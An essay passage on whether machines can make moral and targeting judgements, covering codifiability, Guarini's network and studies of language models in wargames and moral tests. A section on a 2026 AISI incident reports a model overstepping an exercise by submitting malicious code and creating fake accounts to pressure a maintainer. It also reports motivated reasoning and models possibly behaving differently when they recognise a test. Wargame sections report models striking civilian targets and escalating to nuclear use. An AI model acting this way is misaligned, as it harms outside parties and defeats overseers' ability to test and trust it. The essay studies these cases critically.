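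Particularists answer that perhaps wrong acts share only their wrongness, which a person with the right upbringing comes to see directly. Philosophers call this lack of any other common feature the "shapelessness" of the moral. Tsu defends shapelessness in *Shapelessness and predication* and finds no compelling argument against it from Jackson, Pettit and Smith. The position is coherent, but it leaves rather unclear how a child gets from what she sees and hears, such as people hitting each other and taking toys, to recognising wrongness.

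Nearly everyone on both sides of the dispute accepts that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. In principle, then, a table could list every possible situation with its correct verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that such a table would not amount to a set of moral principles. It would consist largely of irrelevant detail and explain nothing, and no one could write it out or look anything up in it.

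Jackson, Pettit and Smith may therefore be right that there is a pattern, and McDowell may also be right that nobody can write it down as usable rules. This is a problem for the argument about machines, because trained models are good at finding patterns that nobody can write down.

### Learning without rules

Purves and colleagues draw on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising artificial intelligence research, to support their claim that machines can only follow code. Dreyfus rejected what he called the field's "epistemic assumption", the belief that a computer could reproduce complex human behaviour by following formal rules, because he thought so much of what a skilled person knows is tacit. Bellaby similarly argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that autonomous weapons are too restricted by their coding to be full ethical agents, and that machine learning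 only makes them seem to make their own decisions.

Phones recognise faces every day, although nobody can write down usable rules for telling a man from his brother. A phone does follow instructions, but they tell it to multiply and add numbers, and none of them is a rule about faces. It stores what it has learned about faces in its weights. A parallel argument would conclude that no machine can recognise a face, since machines can only follow code and nobody can write the rules. That argument fails because it uses "code" to mean both the instructions a machine runs and rules about faces.

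On McDowell's account, a good person sees what a situation requires, and acquires that ability through upbringing rather than from a formula. If he is right, training a network on examples looks more like moral education than writing a program does. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles.

The philosopher Guarini trained a small neural network, the Moral Case Classifier, to judge cases in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or lets the other die. Each case adds a motive or a consequence from a short list, such as revenge, self-defence or saving many innocent lives. The network receives the case one phrase at a time and processes each phrase in 24 internal units, whose values it carries forward as a kind of working memory. Training pushes its output towards 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it is not. Guarini trained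 the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned much better when it gave a verdict as the case unfolded than when it gave one only at the end.

Some of the cases come from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up and somebody has connected your kidneys to a dying violinist, who will need them for nine months. Thomson asks whether you may disconnect yourself and let him die. In the training examples, Guarini labelled letting someone die to escape such an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. The network trained on only four examples of each, then classified 33 new cases of each according to the same pattern, with no exceptions.

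Guarini's network had no rule about burdens, so he tested what it had learned. It classified the bare case "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although he had never trained it on that case. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless blank, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped a burden, the network classified the act as permissible. He concluded that killing counted against an act and escape from a burden counted in its favour. With invented numbers, killing might contribute −3 and escape +2, for a total of −1. The network behaved as if it had what moral philosophers call pro tanto reasons.

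Dancy had hoped that networks would vindicate a morality without principles, but the network seemed to have picked up modest principles that nobody had given it. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, an earlier paper by Guarini, had already raised doubts on this point, and *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) used research on neural networks to argue that moral knowledge can be general without consisting of exceptionless rules. This middle position is enough to damage the argument about weapons, because it suggests that a system can respond to moral considerations and weigh them in new combinations without anyone having written a moral code for it to follow.

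A network this small supports only limited conclusions. It received its cases in phrases such as "kills" and "in self-defence", so a person had already done the hardest part of battlefield judgement, recognising a particular movement in a doorway as an act of self-defence. Guarini himself says that the network performs only a low-level task and does no reasoning or reflection.

A defender of the original argument can still insist that a trained network is a kind of code. Guarini's has fewer than a thousand weights, and someone could work out its verdicts on a pocket calculator without thinking about right and wrong. If finite arithmetic counts as code, machines can only follow code. But then the claim that moral judgement cannot be codified means that no finite calculation, however large, could produce sound moral verdicts. McDowell's examples show only that people cannot write a satisfactory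 code in words. Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short enough for somebody to use as a premise in reasoning. McDowell has a good case that morality has no complete surveyable code, but machines are not limited to surveyable codes.

Arandjelović asks what interpretation could be if not mechanistic, given that brains obey the laws of physics just as a boiling kettle does. This doesn't prove that a computer could interpret too, but anyone who says it couldn't needs to explain what the brain adds. Purves and colleagues suggest consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust one's principles and verdicts until they fit together, without choosing among them. They think a computer could have none of these, and note that only a minority of philosophers expect machines to replicate consciousness. They may be right, but their argument now rests on a contested view about minds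 and depends little on the claim that morality can't be codified.

### What a trained machine may have missed

Even if a machine could learn moral judgement from examples, someone would have to choose the examples and label them. Jiang (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, introduced Delphi, a system trained on large numbers of people's ethical judgements. It learned, for instance, that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) cites other critics' objection that an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority view, which isn't necessarily correct. Guarini's labels have the same problem. A philosopher who thought it permissible to kill to escape an imposed burden could have trained a network just as successfully to give the opposite verdict.

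Disagreement about the right answers is a bigger problem for some moral questions than for others. Hardly anybody disputes that soldiers may not shoot prisoners, so a developer could collect thousands of labelled cases of that sort. For proportionality, there are no agreed labels to collect. A machine might still learn good judgement, as young officers do from instructors who disagree, but nobody could confirm that it had.

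A model that classifies every training example correctly may also fail on new cases. Suppose that in every training image the fighters wear camouflage and the civilians don't. The model could get a perfect score by learning to spot either fighters or camouflage, and the difference would appear only when the weapon encountered a civilian in camouflage, such as a farmer in an army-surplus jacket. Schieman makes the same point about law. A machine trained on examples of lawful attacks would learn something that closely resembles the rule that it must never target civilians, but not the rule itself. Nobody could be sure how close the resemblance was, because nobody can read the learned rule off the weights.

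Engineers could, and probably should, add a separate program that blocks any attack on a person the model classifies as a civilian. But that program depends on the model's classification, so it would not protect a civilian whom the model mistakes for a combatant because he is wearing a military surplus jacket.

Schieman also calls learned systems brittle, meaning that they are good at cases that lie between the ones they know and poor at anything further away. That was fair of many models when ChatGPT was new, but it is too strong for current language models, which handle many tasks that their examples never covered. Schieman himself allowed that new abilities might emerge as the networks grew. The camouflage problem is harder to solve by making models more capable, because a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule, and a very capable model can still settle on the wrong one.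 Children face the same difficulty but generalise much as other people do, perhaps because they have similar bodies, fears and attachments. A machine is not guaranteed to generalise in the same way.

A related reply is that a machine may give the right verdict without grasping why it is right. Schieman distinguishes complying with a rule from following it. As he types, he complies with a rule requiring shoes at the computer, but he isn't following it, because no such rule exists and it doesn't explain what he does. Similarly, a weapon might spare every surrendering soldier it meets because it never fires at people who stand still. It would also spare a sniper who was standing still, and it would shoot a man stumbling forward with his hands up.

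The practical version of this worry can be tested. Investigators can change one fact at a time and see whether the machine's verdict changes when it should and only then. Guarini's blank verb was a simple test of this kind. We judge whether people have understood a reason in roughly the same way, by seeing what they do in other cases and asking them to explain themselves. A machine that did well on a wide range of such tests would have some claim to have understood too. Some critics would still object, on grounds separate from codifiability, that killing a person without appreciating the reasons is wrong in itself, even if the verdict is always correct.

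### The version that survives

The argument does not prove that no machine could ever make moral judgements. If "code" means rules that people can write down and use, machines are not limited to following such rules. If it means any calculation at all, nobody has shown that moral judgement cannot be calculated.

A more modest argument still holds. Some attacks, especially those on people in places where civilians live, require moral judgement after the weapon is switched on. Nobody can write that judgement down as a complete set of rules, so nobody can check a weapon against such rules before using it. A machine trained on examples may have learned something other than moral judgement that happens to agree with those examples. A commander should therefore not leave such decisions to a machine without good evidence of how it behaves in cases unlike its training examples. Where experts disagree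 on the right answers, it is unclear what that evidence could be.

Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that better technology could not weaken, but better testing can weaken this one, at least where people agree on what the machine should do. The objection also applies to humans up to a point, since nobody can check a sniper against a complete moral code either. But armies have long experience of how people behave in situations that no rule covers. Whoever sent Scharre's team up the mountain presumably gave them no instructions about little girls with goats, and could assume they wouldn't shoot such a child. To rely on a machine in the same way, a commander would first have to find out what it does when its instructions don't cover the case.

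## How language models perform on moral and targeting decisions

Researchers have begun to study what machines do when no rule settles a case, mostly by giving moral problems to language models. They have tested commercial models, not the software inside weapons. Armies already use such models to draft plans and compare options, so the results are most relevant to decision-support systems. They would also be relevant to an autonomous weapon controlled by a language model.

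A model can do well on one kind of moral test and badly on another. Some tests measure how closely a model's answers match people's (agreement). Others measure whether its answers fit together and stay the same when nothing relevant has changed (consistency). A few measure what the model does when it has a task to finish and the means to do harm (conduct). A commander would care most about conduct, but there is more evidence about agreement and consistency because they can be tested with questionnaires, which are cheaper.

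### Choosing targets in a simulated war

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had language models run countries in a simulated air war. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and involved six countries, all controlled by the same model. Every turn, the model picked three actions for each country from a list of 30, of which half were non-violent and half were strikes. Five of the strikes hit military targets, such as an airbase, and five hit "dual-use" infrastructure that serves both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power station. The other five hit a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

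The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on those last five targets per simulation:

civilian target rate = civilian strikes in all simulations ÷ number of simulations

The dual-use target rate is the same calculation for bridges, power stations and the like. Drinkall treats the civilian rate as a count of "red lines" crossed, because these strikes breach distinction. Dual-use strikes are a "grey zone", since they may be lawful if they satisfy proportionality. With 30 simulations for each model, the results were:

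| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | a sixth | 14.77 |

With six countries each taking three actions a turn, a simulation involves 252 choices. Llama chose civilian targets most often, but still less than 2% of the time. Even so, an army would not keep a staff officer who proposed bombing a hospital or a refugee camp in two exercises out of three. Llama chose civilian targets more often than Gemini, by a margin too large to put down to chance, while GPT-4o did not differ reliably from either. The three models were similar on dual-use targets.

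Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a fixed casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks of the past decade: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Nine strikes on bridges and one on a hospital would average (9 × 5 + 210) ÷ 10 = 25.5 casualties per strike. Across all three models, this average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Wars do escalate, and every country here faced five opponents run by the same model, so any tendency to retaliate more harshly would have compounded. Whatever the cause, someone who checked only the first few turns would have judged the models too favourably.

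Half the actions on the simulation's list are strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. No human officers played the same game. The figures are reasonable for comparing these three models, but they are a poor guide to how many hospitals any of them would propose bombing in a real headquarters.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2026 put newer models into crises between nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, 329 turns in all, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both models announced an intended action and then privately chose what to do, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose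 a lesser nuclear move that a random accident built into the game escalated to all-out war.

Deadlines seem to have had a large effect. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cannot be sure the time limit caused the increase, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing badly. A game that ends with a winner may well discourage concessions, but people in real crises often feel they are in that kind of contest too.

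Models seem to escalate much less when they answer one question at a time. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

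GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The scenarios differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone who had seen only its answers to single questions as an adviser would not have expected how it played under a deadline.

### Agreement with people

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people about whom a driverless car should spare when it is bound to kill someone. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put thousands of these dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, which included different models and the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off.

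The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as whether the people at risk are young or old, how many there are, and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it shifted a model's choices, which gives nine numbers for the model (m) and nine for people (h). The distance between them is:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Larger models made decisions closer to people's. The distance was roughly proportional to size⁻⁰·¹⁰, where size is the number of weights, so a model with ten times as many weights is about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explains only about half of the variation between models. Step-by-step reasoning also brought models, especially small ones, closer to people's decisions.

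This is decent evidence that larger models have absorbed more of what people prefer, but it doesn't show that the models or the people are right. Most of the people were from Western countries, and the nine factors include a pedestrian's social status and physical fitness. A model could move closer to the human average by giving social status the weight that people gave it, even though a civilian's social status has no weight under the law of war.

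A study of kidney transplants shows that disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models in 19 configurations on cases that psychologists had already put to people. In each case, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of behaviour, such as heavy drinking, that may have damaged his own kidneys. People rated such a patient's responsibility for his behaviour at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43.

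People and models differed on who should get the kidney. Among the people, 67.6% gave it to the patient with no such history. Models that reasoned step by step chose that patient in 9.4% of their answers, and the other models did in 24.7%. Most models opted for a random choice.

Hosseini and colleagues do not interpret this as a failure to act on a moral judgement. The models also rated deciding on the basis of behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. When a model had rated the patient highly responsible and then chose at random, its written reasoning usually mentioned the responsibility but gave priority to equal treatment. This position is coherent, and many doctors would defend it. The models' answers seem to reflect a different view from most people's about how much blame should count against a patient, and a majority of 67.6% does not establish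 which view is correct.

The "decision" in this study was also a questionnaire answer, about a hypothetical kidney allocation. The gap is therefore between two things the models said. Whether what a model says predicts what it does is a separate question.

### Consistency

Jensen and colleagues tested consistency by putting every question to every model five times, shuffling the order of the options. On escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the questions, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Some of this variation arose because the researchers used a setting that lets chance affect each answer. But people often run these models that way, and a commander who asked only once would not know what other answers the model might have given.

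The model's choices also depended on which country it was advising. It chose a nuclear option 31% of the time on average for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. This gap may be bias, or it may reflect real differences between the two states' doctrines. A consistent model isn't necessarily safe, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

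A good adviser should change its answer when someone gives it a reason, and preferably not when someone only pressures it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, collected 972,000 answers from nine models after telling them, without any argument, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. The favoured answer was sometimes the one the benchmark counts as correct and sometimes not. An officer who tells a planning tool that the lawyers have approved a strike, without giving their reasons, applies the same sort of pressure.

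Kim and Flanigan compared two rates:

asymmetry = share of wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure ÷ share of right answers abandoned under misleading pressure

A ratio well above 1 means that a model yields more readily to pressure toward the right answer than to pressure toward the wrong one. The ratio averaged 1.58 across the models on factual questions but 1.04 on moral questions, where they yielded about equally often to both kinds of pressure. Asking the models to reason step by step made them yield more to both kinds, and telling them to judge independently made them yield less to both.

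The moral result is weaker than it looks. Before any pressure, the models chose the "correct" moral answer from two options only 50.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. If a model was guessing, a change of answer under pressure is weak evidence that it abandoned a moral judgement. The score is surprisingly low even for these fairly old models, and may be partly due to how the researchers recast the questions as a choice between A and B. Guessing is not the whole explanation, however, because even when models had given correct answers with more than 90% confidence, misleading pressure led them to abandon 41% of those answers on moral questions and 19% on factual ones. The models also differed widely, with GPT-4o abandoning 13% of its correct moral answers and the smaller GPT-4o mini 68%.

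Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for a more basic kind of consistency. They imagine a model choosing among three targets of equal military value. Striking the first would make civilians watch enemy soldiers die, striking the second would destroy an ally's tanks, and striking the third would wreck a religious site. Suppose the model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. It could give a thoughtful reason for each judgement, but it can't be choosing the least wrong target, because it has judged each target worse than one of the others.

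Judgements that avoid such circles are transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Wasson and colleagues tested five models on short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. They presented all 21 possible pairs of these kinds at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. They used the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so they didn't have to ask repeatedly.

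The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets (60%) when the model had only to favour the higher-ranked wrong in each pair, however slightly. That fell to eight sets (13%) when the researchers required a probability of at least 90% in every pair. Only 13 sets (22%) fitted the looser assumption that a model draws on several sensible rankings, as a group of reasonable people might. GPT-5.2 did best by a wide margin. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the contradictions in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

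Averaging hid nearly all of this. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a tidy ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at or near the bottom, much as most people have. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 70% | 40% |
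| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

In the first set, the model's judgements are circular, since it finds A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the second set, they are circular in the opposite direction. Averaging the two sets gives a consistent order, A then B then C, which the model followed in neither set. Takemoto's distances are also based on averages over thousands of dilemmas, so a model could be close to people on average and still judge individual cases erratically.

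A machine must at least be able to rank wrongs to weigh them. Consistent ranking takes little moral insight, since an alphabetical ranking of targets would also be perfectly transitive.

### Answering and acting

The best evidence on how models act comes from an unplanned incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could hack into a simulated computer network. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, went outside the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack did no harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unauthorised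 actions that affected real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a made-up character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model attacked because it wrongly believed this. If so, it had made what Purves and colleagues would call an empirical mistake, and better information should have prevented the attack.

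The investigators recreated the moment just before the model sent the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The investigators made versions of this summary with up to 16 added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. For each version, they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task.

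After about four additions, the model usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. It mostly stopped only when the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

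The written reasoning offers a partial explanation. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly bad arguments of this kind, all of which supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, though they say the evidence for that cause is indirect.

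Järviniemi and colleagues studied only hacking exercises, in which nobody's life was at stake. But a model told to destroy rocket launchers would have to decide whether a man on the road was carrying one. If its training had favoured finishing the job, it might find reasons to conclude that a drainpipe was a launcher, while still answering a question about the law impeccably. A hint of this appeared in Payne's games when, just before a deadline, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign of several strikes and described it as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater".

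Testing what a model does will not necessarily show why it does it. In a further experiment with 100 simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an email account. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, tried in 1% of runs, and when it held back it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. If neither model attacked in a run, an observer who saw only the result could not have told them apart. Schieman's distinction between complying with a rule and following it is useful here, because a model that merely complies may attack once the obstacle is gone.

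### Artificial tests, inconsistent people and newer models

Critics can fairly say that these multiple-choice tests are artificial. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, where their alternative was to cooperate on conditions. A real adviser could also have asked for more information. But military planners do give commanders a short list of options to compare, and the fixed lists distorted the answers less than these figures might suggest. The models proposed 40 alternatives, and at least one of two expert readers matched 28 of them to the answer that the same model usually gave from the original list.

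The more serious worry is that a deployed model would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and perhaps extra training, any of which could make it better or worse. That is a good reason to test the finished system rather than rely on results for the commercial model inside it.

People are inconsistent too. Their verdicts on moral cases depend on the order in which they hear them, and the officers and academics who judged civilian casualties disagreed widely. Soldiers also do things they would condemn if asked. The studies by Drinkall, Payne and Jensen's team had no human players or advisers to compare with the models, so their results can't show that the models did worse than people would have. But both nuclear studies cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Wasson and colleagues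 also cite research that found people's moral judgements to be transitive under suitable statistical models.

Pointing out that humans are inconsistent too partly answers anyone who demands perfection from a machine, but it is a weaker answer when the machine's inconsistency is unfamiliar. An experienced commander has some idea of when a tired lieutenant's judgement is likely to fail. Hardly anyone would guess that a model's answer about physical harm might depend on whether the harm came first or second in the question.

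Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies. Drinkall tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were old by the end of 2026, as were most of the models in the study of pressure. Wasson and colleagues had to switch off step-by-step reasoning to get their probabilities, and nobody yet knows whether reasoning would make the rankings more orderly. But Kim and Flanigan found that models with better factual knowledge were no better at telling good moral pressure from bad, and in the kidney study reasoning, if anything, moved the models' decisions further from people's.

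The hacking exercises include the most recent models, and the trend differs by developer. Among OpenAI's models, the share of runs with an attempted attack rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Among Anthropic's models, the share fell sharply after Mythos 5, to 1% or less, and was 0% for Opus 5.5.

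This result is less encouraging because the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether its successors behaved better or were just better at recognising a test. An army trying out a weapon on a range would have the same problem if the model inside could tell an exercise from a battle. If the model attacked the wrong person on the range, the testers would have a reason not to field it, but perfect behaviour there wouldn't show that it would behave well in battle, because it may only have recognised the exercise.

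## Whether better results would justify machine killing

An army can't be certain how either machines or soldiers will behave in battle. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could one day obey the law of war better than people do. As *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* explains, he asks that a robot do better than the average soldier, not that it be morally perfect.

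His main evidence about the average soldier is a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted hitting or kicking a civilian, or damaging Iraqi property, when they didn't need to. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and more than a third thought torture acceptable if it would save a comrade's life. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls the number of crimes that troops admitted, or saw and didn't report, "staggering".

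The survey covered one army in one occupation. Much of what the troops admitted to was kicking people and breaking things, which an armed drone could not do, so the survey is better evidence about discipline than about targeting. Heavy fighting may also have caused both the anger and the mistreatment, in which case removing the anger would prevent only some of the mistreatment.

Still, Arkin's explanation of why robots might do better is plausible. A robot can hold fire without risking a soldier's life, and it would not kill to avenge a dead friend. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person, and it would not necessarily stick to a first impression, as frightened people often do.

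Autonomous weapons would also benefit soldiers, because fewer of them would have to make decisions about life and death and live with them afterwards. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that this would give states strong moral reasons to use a weapon that obeys the law of war as well as the average drone crew does.

### The ethical governor

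Arkin also designed a mechanism, which he calls an "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and can veto attacks but never propose them. It works in five steps:

1. The robot's planning software proposes a strike, and the governor collects what the sensors and intelligence reports indicate about the target and its surroundings.
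2. The governor checks the strike against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. One breach is enough to block it.
3. It then looks for an obligation, meaning an order or mission rule that requires the robot to attack this kind of target. If there is none, the robot holds its fire even when an attack would be lawful.
4. It estimates the civilian casualties and compares them with a limit that depends on how important the target is. If the estimate is too high, it tries a different weapon, aim point or firing position.
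5. If some combination passes, it releases the weapon. Otherwise it suppresses the strike.

In short, the robot fires only if all three conditions hold:

no prohibition applies, and
at least one obligation applies, and
expected civilian casualties ≤ limit for this target

In the earlier example, a strike endangers a block of flats, with an estimate of 12 casualties at night and six by day. If the limit were eight, the governor would search at night for a smaller bomb or a different aim point, and would suppress the strike if nothing brought the estimate down to eight. The planning software could propose the strike again in the morning, when the estimate would be within the limit.

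The law allowed Scharre's team to shoot the girl with the radio on the mountain, but because of the third step, a robot with this governor would not have shot her unless somebody had ordered it to attack Taliban lookouts.

The governor depends on someone having already solved the hardest problems. Where there is a cemetery or a surrendering man, it receives only a label that other software has attached to part of an image. If that software mistakes a drainpipe for a rocket launcher, every later check will run correctly on a false description. The second step needs rules that cover the case, which brings back the problem of codifiability. The fourth needs a number for how many civilian deaths a target would justify, and experts can't agree on one.

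Arkin has suggested that a person could watch the robot's reasoning and step in before it did something wrong. That would help, but the weapon would lose much of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive, and the supervision would fail wherever the enemy jammed the radio link.

The governor could be good at enforcing decisions that people have already made. A soldier may know that he must not shoot prisoners and do it anyway, but a program that has correctly identified a prisoner would not. The governor is therefore suited to preventing the kind of misconduct found in the Surgeon General's survey, but it would have done little for Ramos's platoon, which was mistaken about the facts.

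### Heller and his critics

Heller makes a broader case against relying on people. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023), he lists biases that distort soldiers' judgement, such as overconfidence and the habit of noticing only what fits an existing belief, and doubts that training can do much about them in complex situations. On obeying the law, he writes that "humans are the problem, not the solution". He thinks that identifying combatants and recognising surrender take little more than object recognition, and he believes machines now match people at that.

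Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who study the ethics of military technology, replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. He had complained that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier, and they answer that he idealises the machines he compares with soldiers. They point out that two of his figures come from companies' own publicity. One firm advertised 94.78% accuracy at recognising objects, and another claimed nearly 95% certainty for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels.

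Even if those figures held in a war, a system could still flag more unarmed people than armed ones. Suppose ten people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed, and a system classifies 95% of both armed and unarmed people correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the armed people as armed, along with about 50 of the unarmed ones.

Schwarz and Renic would rather judge systems by what they do in use. Their main example is the US military's Project Maven, which let officers approve up to 80 targets an hour. A person approved each target, so the example counts against hurried people at least as much as against machines. It is still a fair warning that armies often want speed from the technology.

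They call the belief that machines will morally outperform soldiers "an article of faith". That fairly describes the current evidence, though the opposite prediction also takes some faith. They accept that better data and hardware will ease some of the problems. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) still treats the question as an ongoing debate. Heller closed the journal's symposium with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

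Some critics also reject Arkin's standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse himself by pointing out that other units kill three. But if a commander's only options are a robot that would kill two civilians and a platoon that would kill three, insisting on the platoon means one more civilian dies. The case for machines also doesn't have to rest on adding up lives. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends autonomous weapons while accepting just war theory's assumption that one person's rights do not simply give way to a larger total of benefits for others.

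Heller objects most deeply to arguments that would rule out autonomous weapons whatever the results, because states would then have to forgo them even if doing so meant more dead civilians and more needless suffering. Schwarz and Renic reply that the harms and benefits are harder to measure than he assumes, and that duty and dignity also count. Whether they are right about duty and dignity depends on what would be wrong with letting a machine kill if it got better results.

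### Killing for the right reasons

The second argument that Purves and colleagues make grants better results from the start:

1. Anyone who decides whether a person lives or dies in war should decide for the right reasons.
2. A machine doesn't act for reasons at all.
3. So there is something wrong with leaving such a decision to a machine, even if it decides correctly.

The first premise extends an old idea from just war theory, the main Western tradition of thought about when and how to fight. Under this theory, a state needs the right intention as well as a just cause to go to war. Purves and colleagues think a soldier deciding whether to kill also needs the right intention, and they find support in Augustine. They also give the example of a man who brings Mary flowers, which is generous if he wants to cheer her up but spiteful if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous.

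Purves and colleagues use two imaginary soldiers to argue that the point also applies to war. One, the racist soldier, fights for a country that is defending itself. He obeys every rule and kills only enemy combatants, but he kills them because he hates their race. Purves and colleagues expect most people to find it wrong to send him to fight.

A machine doesn't hate anyone, so Purves and colleagues add a second soldier, a sociopath, in a passage that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. This soldier isn't cruel and takes no pleasure in killing. Perhaps he joins up because he loves following orders. He respects distinction and proportionality, but he never counts the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it, which is exactly why he is good at his job. Purves and colleagues think that anyone uneasy about deploying him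 should also be uneasy about deploying a machine.

Most people are probably uneasy about him, but perhaps because they wonder what he would do if his orders changed. The story stipulates that he obeys the rules, but readers may not quite believe it. If he had served for twenty years and harmed fewer civilians than anyone else in his unit, they would surely be less uneasy. A little unease might remain, and only that part would support the argument.

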